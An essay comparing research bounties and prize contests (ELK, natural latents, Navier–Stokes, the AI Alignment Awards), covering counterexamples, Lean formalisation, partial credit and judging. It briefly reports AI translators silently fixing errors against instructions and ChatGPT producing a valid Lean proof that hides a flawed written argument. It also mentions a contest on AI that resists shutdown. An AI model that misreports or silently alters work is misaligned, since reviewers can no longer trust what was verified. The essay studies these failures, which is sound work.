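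That helps to explain why the May conjecture was refuted by a counterexample and the April one was not. The May conjecture is also stronger, which makes it harder to prove and easier to refute. But the reader who found the cloned pairs also needed to prove that every Ω fails and didn't, so Wentworth and Lorell would have had to complete the argument themselves before deciding whether it earned anything.

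ARC's matrix question is an exception, because "no" is harder to prove than "yes". To prove "yes", an entrant has to describe one algorithm and show that it works, while proving "no" requires ruling out every possible algorithm. ARC made a "no" answer more feasible by accepting a lower bound that relies on a published hardness assumption.

ARC's approach to ELK also uses counterexamples, with a builder and a breaker taking turns. A breaker who defeats one strategy has shown only that this strategy fails, so ARC's counterexamples to the winning proposals of 2022 left open whether ELK has a solution. More basically, nobody has defined the collection of "possible worlds" that a counterexample must come from, as a mathematical problem would. The judge therefore can't calculate whether the breaker's story belongs to that collection and has to decide whether it is plausible.

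### Valid, on target and damaging

A judge who receives a mathematical counterexample must decide whether it is valid, whether it refutes the problem statement as written, and whether it refutes the claim the author intended. The standard argument that counterexamples are easier to settle than proofs is mostly about the first two questions.

A counterexample is valid if it has the properties its finder claims. Any competent reader can check this, though Gillen and Harwood needed several days to be sure of their counterexample to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

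A valid example can still fail to answer the problem as written. Strictly speaking, the fire alarm example must have its zero probabilities removed before it refutes the resampling lemma. Another example, two strings that share half their bits, defeated a strategy by ruling out a bound that Alfred and Jeremy had hoped to prove. It did not refute the conjecture, because the shared half is a perfect deterministic latent.

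The author's intention is harder to establish, and sometimes nobody can ask the author. Paul Erdős, who attached cash prizes to many of his problems, died in 1996. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of a machine-checked proof, describes one such dispute. The first answer from an AI system settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Participants in an online forum then agreed on what the real problem was. On 5 January 2026 a user called Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to their version, and the group eventually accepted the problem as solved.

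Judging what a result has settled can take expert time even if the mathematics is correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems screened 700 of Erdős's problems that a database labelled "open". Human experts then evaluated the results and classed 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, but the other eight problems already had published solutions.

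### Why the intended claim makes a refutation hard to price

Suppose an author states a strong claim but would be happy with any of several weaker ones. A proof of the strong claim also proves the weaker ones, but after a counterexample the author still has to work out which weaker claims survive and whether any is worth having.

The April bounty fits this pattern. A proof with C = 2 would also have proved the claim for every larger constant, but a refutation of C = 3 might have left C = 4 open. The terms required Wentworth and Lorell to judge how much hope such a refutation left. To do that in 2025, they would have had to know whether a larger constant works, which was the question they were offering money to answer. Lorell's theorem settled that question more than a year later.

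The maximal redund counterexamples rule out every constant, so a larger factor can't save the conjecture, but a version restricted to variables with a suitable structure might be true. Here too, someone has to guess how likely that is before deciding what the counterexamples are worth.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but a counterexample bounty can be harder to judge because the author may still want to save a weaker version of the claim. One remedy is for the author to state the weakest claim they would still want. A counterexample to that claim leaves nothing to save, so they could reasonably pay for it in full.

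A proof can also miss the intended claim if the author accidentally wrote something too weak. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes how Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, solved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. For a bounty like the one in April, where the authors deliberately asked for a strong result, this is less of a danger than a refutation that doesn't affect anything important.

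### What Lean does to the comparison

In Lean, refuting a statement means proving its negation, so the kernel checks a counterexample the same way it checks a proof, including any accompanying claim about every Δ. This removes most of the difference in the effort needed to check the two. The judge can concentrate on the statement and its definitions instead of following thousands of steps.

Lean can save reviewers a lot of time on a long argument. Gillen and Harwood took about 20 hours to find the invalid step in the August proof. Lean's kernel would have rejected that step as soon as someone had managed to translate the proof that far. But Lean doesn't establish what an author intended, and someone also has to judge the translation.

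*FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, has names for three ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Error induction** turns valid reasoning into a false formal statement.
- **Silent correction** turns invalid reasoning into a true one.
- **Semantic drift** covers the remaining cases, where the formal statement has a different meaning from the original.

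The kernel can help detect the first two, because a prover can try to prove either the formal statement or its negation. The kernel can't rule out drift. *FaithformBench* gives the extreme example of a translator that turns every valid argument into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". Its translations would always preserve whether the reasoning was valid, but they would be worthless.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has a more realistic example. A textbook might state that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. A plausible Lean version leaves out the assumption that the set isn't empty. The empty set is compact, but no function has a maximum there, so the formal statement is false. Like Carla's zero, this counterexample is valid but has no bearing on what the writer meant. In a pilot study of graduate-level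 analysis, 19 percent of the formal statements from a leading translation system had changed the meaning.

### Which mistakes get noticed

For an author who also judges the bounty, a formal statement that is too weak is riskier than a false one. An entrant may prove the weak statement and claim the prize, whereas people tend to notice a false statement because nobody can prove it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, in 13 versions containing about 10,000 problems. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them they produced firm evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These numbers are not error rates, because many versions share the same problems and half of the 398 came from one collection that stated its problems as axioms, which a solver can "prove" simply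 by citing them.

In a smaller test of how such faults affect results, the researchers picked 20 statements with proven faults and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the faulty versions. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak, however, lowered the provers' success rates.

The researchers also asked language models to compare English problems with their Lean translations. On 92 problems with known faults or corrections, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the faults, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right. Newer models may do better. Even at this rate, the false alarms would be tolerable for a bounty with a single theorem, where the author might have half a dozen warnings to read. Checking the warnings for a large collection would take far more human work.

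*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for translating a textbook. If an AI agent proves a statement that doesn't match the book, the project has to undo the change, whereas a faithful statement with no proof counts as progress. When the agent gets stuck on a proof, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the statement goes back for a review of the translation.

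### A correct Lean proof with a wrong explanation

An entrant might submit a written proof and a Lean version of it. If the Lean version passes and its formal statement matches the theorem, the theorem is true, but the written proof can still be wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

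x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT was given a proof that factorises the left side of the inequality as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in the required range. When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

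*LeanSide* (2026) suggests that faulty arguments are particularly likely to change meaning when translated into Lean. The system translates students' written proofs, and experts judged whether it had preserved the meaning of each step. They found 18 unfaithful translations among 1,038 correct steps and 22 among 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times higher. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. The step wouldn't compile as written, so the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the mistake despite an instruction to preserve errors.

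A counterexample in research mathematics can be hard to check. OpenAI has announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Such a solution is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth, but the written argument for it takes more than 95 pages. OpenAI also published a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with the written argument.

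In one lemma, the written proof controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. They think the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

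How much this matters depends on what the author-judge is paying for. A correct formal statement and a proof that passes the checker are enough if they only want to know whether the conjecture is true, but if they are also paying for an explanation, they still have to read it. Lorell avoided any mismatch by not publishing a written proof, but readers wanted a simpler proof because they hoped to learn why the theorem is true.

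Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder in general than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The result covers all possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how hard one short bounty problem is to translate. Entrants can also ask the problem's author what an ambiguous sentence means before they start work, an option the theorem does not include.

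## Partial credit, restated problems and the choice of judge: the cases compared

Here are the six bounties side by side.

| Bounty | What it asked for | Judge | Left to discretion | Promised for partial answers | Changes after the announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | A training strategy that takes a new counterexample to break | ARC | Whether a counterexample is new, and the size of each prize | $5,000 or more for proposals that ARC could still break | Option to add counterexamples to the bar; later deadline | $274,000 paid, but no full solution |
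| Counterfactuals, 2022 | The best post on a possible circularity | Leong | Which post is best | Nothing known | None known | $1,000 to one entrant |
| Matrix completion, 2023 | A fast algorithm, or a proof that none exists | ARC | Clarity of the answer, smaller prizes | Smaller prizes possible | Known diagonal; looser speed target; later deadline | Three awards of $500 |
| Channel capacity, 2023 | A readable description of the best distribution | Wentworth | How useful an answer is | Part or all of the prize for a variation | None known | Some money assured to Benton, amount unknown |
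| Natural latents, April 2025 | A proof with an error of "roughly ε" | Wentworth and Lorell | Bounds well above 3ε, counterexamples | Possible part payment for a counterexample | Closed, then apparently reopened | Proved in 2026 with a large constant; no known payment |
| Maximal redund, May 2025 | A proof that one always exists | Wentworth and Lorell | Size of the bounds, shares, counterexamples | Possible shares for major steps; possible part payment for a counterexample | Total offer cut from $1,000 to $500 | False as written; no known payment |

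In every case, the people who set the problem also judged the answers. ARC's 2022 contest paid about a hundred times the known total from the other five, which was $2,500. ARC had more to spend, but it had also promised in advance to pay for proposals that failed.

### Two ways to respond to a counterexample

After a refutation, the author of a conjecture has to decide what to claim instead. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presented the options as a classroom argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class has noticed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

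V − E + F = 2.

For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Cauchy. We imagine that the surface is rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. We then remove the triangles one by one, again without changing the total, until only one is left. A triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face makes 2.

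A pupil then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so this is two polyhedra. The first pupil joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives a single surface with a total of 3. Delta adds a condition that excludes those too. The first pupil suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula is true.

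Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. Delta keeps the theorem's wording by changing what the words mean, and introduces each new definition only to exclude the latest counterexample. This doesn't help anyone understand why the formula holds for the remaining shapes.

Later in the dialogue, the teacher responds to a different counterexample by returning to the proof. A picture frame with mitred corners has a total of 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof's first step fails here, because nobody can stretch the frame flat after cutting out a face. The teacher makes that step a condition of the theorem, which now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face.

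This condition isn't enough. A small cube sitting on a larger one meets it, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The second step fails here because the top of the larger cube is now a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. The teacher therefore adds that a diagonal must always divide its face. Lakatos calls this method of adding the conditions a proof needs "lemma-incorporation", where a lemma is an intermediate claim in the proof.

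A more cautious pupil restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true for those, but the restriction also excludes many other shapes for which the formula holds, and it doesn't explain why the formula fails for the rest.

But the motive for a definition does not determine its value. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the property Delta's opponent proposed as a joke did identify a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. Its writer thinks mathematicians should celebrate changes of concept made for good reasons.

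### Which changes in the bounties were repairs

Lakatos also separates local counterexamples, which refute a step in a proof, from global ones, which refute the conjecture. The fire alarm was a local counterexample because it refuted the resampling lemma but not the April conjecture. The hundred noisy copies refuted the May conjecture, so they were a global counterexample.

The bounties came closest to lemma-incorporation with the change of measure after the fire alarm, because the new measure satisfies the triangle inequality that the proof needed. But the repaired lemma was about a different quantity, so it did not solve the bounty problem.

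ARC assumed a known diagonal in the matrix problem only to exclude awkward corner cases, which was mild monster-barring. Loosening the required speed was more like the retreat to convex polyhedra, because ARC moved to an easier target without knowing exactly where the difficulty began.

In the comments on *$500 Bounty Problem*, the April announcement, one reader tested a construction by whether its total error stayed below 2(ε + ε + ε), while another asked whether they were right to take the largest error. No counterexample had caused this confusion over sums and maximums. The two tests can give different results. A latent with errors of 0, 0 and 5ε passes the first because its total is less than 6ε, but its largest error is well above the 3ε that the authors had said would be fine. The choice of test could therefore decide whether an entrant with a small constant gets paid.

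The proposals for repairing the May conjecture are harder to classify. Restricting it to sparse hierarchical graphs would be another retreat to safe ground. Letting the allowance grow with the amount of shared information responds to the noisy copies, which showed that small impurities add up when one variable has to cover many others. But lemma-incorporation needs a proof to analyse, and the only existing proof is for the case with no error. Until someone proves a version with a growing allowance, it's hard to tell a repair from a definition that merely lets the counterexample pass.

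In the ELK contest, by contrast, ARC kept the same problem but could add counterexamples that entries had to handle. This made the contest harder for latecomers but never made a valid objection irrelevant.

### For and against restating a problem

The main reason to restate a problem is that the author wants a theorem to use. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell listed several uses for a maximal redund besides settling the April question. They expected it to simplify the numerical search for natural latents. It would probably also be the starting point for a new version of the Telephone Theorem, an earlier result about what information survives a long chain of intermediaries. None of these uses requires the conjecture to hold exactly as posted. If the author leaves a false statement up, people may also spend weeks trying to prove it.

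However, a solver has only the published text to work from. If an author can decide what the problem was after reading an answer, the offer is little more than a promise to pay for answers the author likes. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue faces this temptation. He says that one can remove triangles from the edge of the flattened network in any order, but a pupil finds an order that splits the network in two and spoils the count. The teacher says he could claim to have meant only triangles whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He refuses, because honesty forbids "surreptitious changes in my position", and openly replaces his claim with a new one.

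The same difficulty now arises with the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Its official description lets an entrant prove either that smooth flows stay smooth with no outside force acting on them, or that some flow breaks down, possibly under such a force. Both could be true, since a forced flow might break down even if no unforced one ever does. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced a claimed proof of the breakdown alternatives in September 2026, and it uses a smooth, nonzero force.

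Scientific American reported that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined the problem without the force. It is unclear whether the method works without a force, and some mathematicians may regard the solution as a loophole. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled, as MathWorld reports, and said it would follow its prize rules in evaluating the work and assigning credit. Those rules favour the solver here, because they tie eligibility to the official description. The unforced problem remains open, and anyone could still fund work on it.

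An author can respect both arguments by judging each answer against the version of the problem its writer read, then restating the problem for later entrants. At worst, the author pays once for an answer they didn't want. That seems reasonable for a $500 bounty, since it helps people trust the author's next one.

### Paying for part of an answer

Payment by judgement is the most flexible method and gives entrants the least information. It let ARC reward an analysis of the matrix problem that no list of prizes would have covered. But it works well only if the judge eventually decides, and a decision on the counterexamples to the May conjecture has been pending since 2025.

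The Clay Mathematics Institute's rule for such cases leaves it plenty of discretion. For the Navier–Stokes and P versus NP problems, the institute evaluates a proof and a disproof by the same procedure, much as ARC did with its matrix questions. For the other problems, it first considers whether a counterexample "effectively resolves" the question. If so, it may recommend the full prize. If a reformulated problem survives, the finder may get only a small award. The award therefore depends on one opinion about how much of the problem is left, and the institute keeps its deliberations private, normally for at least fifty years. Still, someone with a counterexample knows from the rules that an award between nothing and a million dollars is possible.

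Payment by relative contribution, which Wentworth and Lorell offered in May 2025, requires a way of measuring contributions. The race to improve Lorell's constant shows how much the measure matters. Suppose somebody divides $500 among the people responsible for four reductions, treating "below 7" as 7. They could pay for each unit removed from the constant, or pay the same amount every time it halves:

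| Reduction | Paid per unit | Paid per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 to 698 | $304 | $84 |
| 698 to 517 | $51 | $27 |
| 517 to 96 | $119 | $152 |
| 96 to 7 | $25 | $237 |

The last reduction earns the least under one rule and the most under the other. Neither rule pays Lorell for showing that a finite constant exists, which was arguably the largest contribution. The Clay Mathematics Institute would at least consider that contribution, because its rules call for special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. If it does, the institute may include the earlier author in the award.

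A promise to share the prize may not be necessary when the sum is small. The terms of *$500 Bounty Problem* contained no such promise, but one reader still posted an unfinished approach there "in case it helps anyone", which was to group values of the latent that lead to nearly the same predictions. Someone else, evidently one of the authors, posted a trick for bounding KL divergences. If a winning proof had used that trick under the May rules, the judges would have had to assess their own contribution too.

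A fixed score sets the threshold before anyone sees the entries. ALTER, a research group, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to its "learning-theoretic" agenda, which approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning. Entries were due by October 2023 and needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Vanessa Kosoy, who announced the prize, named several existing results that would have been good enough.

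Kosoy was to choose three finalists, and a panel of her and three others would then score each one from 0 to 4. The finalist with the highest total would win, provided it had at least 12 of the 16 points. This limited the power of any one panelist. An entry could still reach 12 points with a zero from one judge if the other three gave it full marks, and an entry with a 4 from one judge would still need 8 points from the others. But Kosoy could exclude an entry on her own by not choosing it as a finalist.

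ALTER's system gives no partial credit, so it would not have helped someone like Dev, whose theorem was weaker than Ana had asked for. A total score of 12 can earn $50,000, but 11 earns nothing. The panel also planned to keep the scores private, so an unsuccessful finalist wouldn't learn how close they had come. Scores suit a prize for the best contribution to a broad programme, but a bounty for one theorem would do better with a price for each result its author can describe in advance.

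### Judges who didn't run the contest

The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 invited proposals on two problems: how to stop an AI system from learning a goal its developers didn't intend, and how to build one that doesn't resist being shut down. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, there were 118 submissions and two rounds of judging. Four people judged the first round, and Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the second. Seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000 each, and honourable mentions earned $1,000.

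The organisers had said that problems like these weren't yet defined well enough for precise grading. They published a judge's comment on each winning entry but no scores. Wentworth wrote that one proposal "isn't particularly promising", though it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Its author received $11,000. Like ARC in the ELK contest, the judges rewarded ability as well as results.

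Separate judges also made a conflict of interest easier to handle. Ethan Perez, an adviser to the contest, was one of four authors of a winning paper, and the organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three.

The judges were more independent of the organisers than of the problems. The shutdown problem came from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, and the other problem came from a paper led by Lauro Langosco, one of the first-round judges. Such overlap is probably unavoidable in a small field, where the people best able to judge an answer often wrote the question. Some machine-learning researchers complained that the panel came from a small circle with few publications at the main machine-learning conferences. They expected the judging to be fair but thought outsiders would doubt it.

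### What the remedies would cost

**A dated statement** is the easiest remedy. The author dates every change, keeps the old text and has one page showing whether the offer is open. This would have prevented the contradictory notices in late 2025 about the April bounty, and helped matrix entrants who never saw the looser target in the comments. The AI Alignment Awards had a similar problem when an entrant noticed that the official rules allowed one entry per question but the website allowed several. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* are dated and expressly replace all earlier versions. They need to be clear because, under those rules, the institute gives no further guidance. ARC is willing to answer emails, which is kinder to entrants, but only the person who asks sees the answer.

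With a fixed constant, entrants would have known in April 2025 whether a bound of 9ε was good enough, and the authors wouldn't have had to decide this about their own proof. But if they had fixed the constant at 3, they would probably have been offering money for something impossible.

They could have derived a better figure from an example they cared about. For the loaded die, the latent that records which sixteenth of the range contains the bias has a total error of about 0.7 bits, and a constant latent has 3.4 bits. A theorem about total error therefore gives new information about the die only if its factor is below about 4.9. They could have offered the full $500 for any factor below that and, say, $100 for a proof that any finite factor works. Lorell's first theorem would then have earned $100, with no argument about whether 1771 is reasonable.

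**Offering a stated price for refuting the wording** means spending a little money, and some time on trivial objections. A promise of $100 might have persuaded the reader who found the noisy copies to prove the missing step, and it would have given them grounds to ask for a decision. To limit the number of claims, an author could pay only for the first counterexample to each version of the statement. A good test for when the money is due, based on the Clay rule, is whether the author has to reformulate the problem. By that test, whoever showed ARC that an unknown diagonal entry matters would have been paid when ARC edited its question. If the counterexample also refutes the weakest claim the author wants, the full prize is a fairer reward.

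**An outside judge** is expensive compared with a $500 bounty. At $50 an hour, the 20 hours that Gillen and Harwood spent on the August 2025 proof would cost twice the prize, and they had not found the flaw by reading alone. A waiting period would have cost less. If the authors had waited three months before claiming their own bounty, the flaw would have emerged first.

Outside judges make more sense for disputes over what a problem means. Someone with no stake in the research programme could have decided in an afternoon whether the noisy copies fall within the May counterexample clause. An author could name such a person in the announcement and pay them only if an entrant appeals. But in a contest like ELK, an appeal judge would need to know the subject nearly as well as ARC does, and with 197 proposals there could have been many appeals.

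**A formal statement published in advance** would have settled whether the April errors were to be added or limited separately, and which divergence counts. This is feasible for a problem of this size, since one reader wrote the conjecture in Lean without using AI. Requiring a formal proof as well would have stopped the false claim of August 2025, but it would also have excluded entrants who could prove the theorem but not formalise the proof. Formalising was harder in 2025 than a year later, when Lorell had better language models to help him. A sensible compromise is to accept written proofs but pay only after someone has formalised them or a waiting period has passed.

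This remedy has no obvious use for the ELK contest or the channel capacity bounty, where the difficulty was saying what a good answer would look like. It also doesn't protect authors from flaws in their own problem statements. A faithful Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem would have allowed the outside force too, because the official description does.
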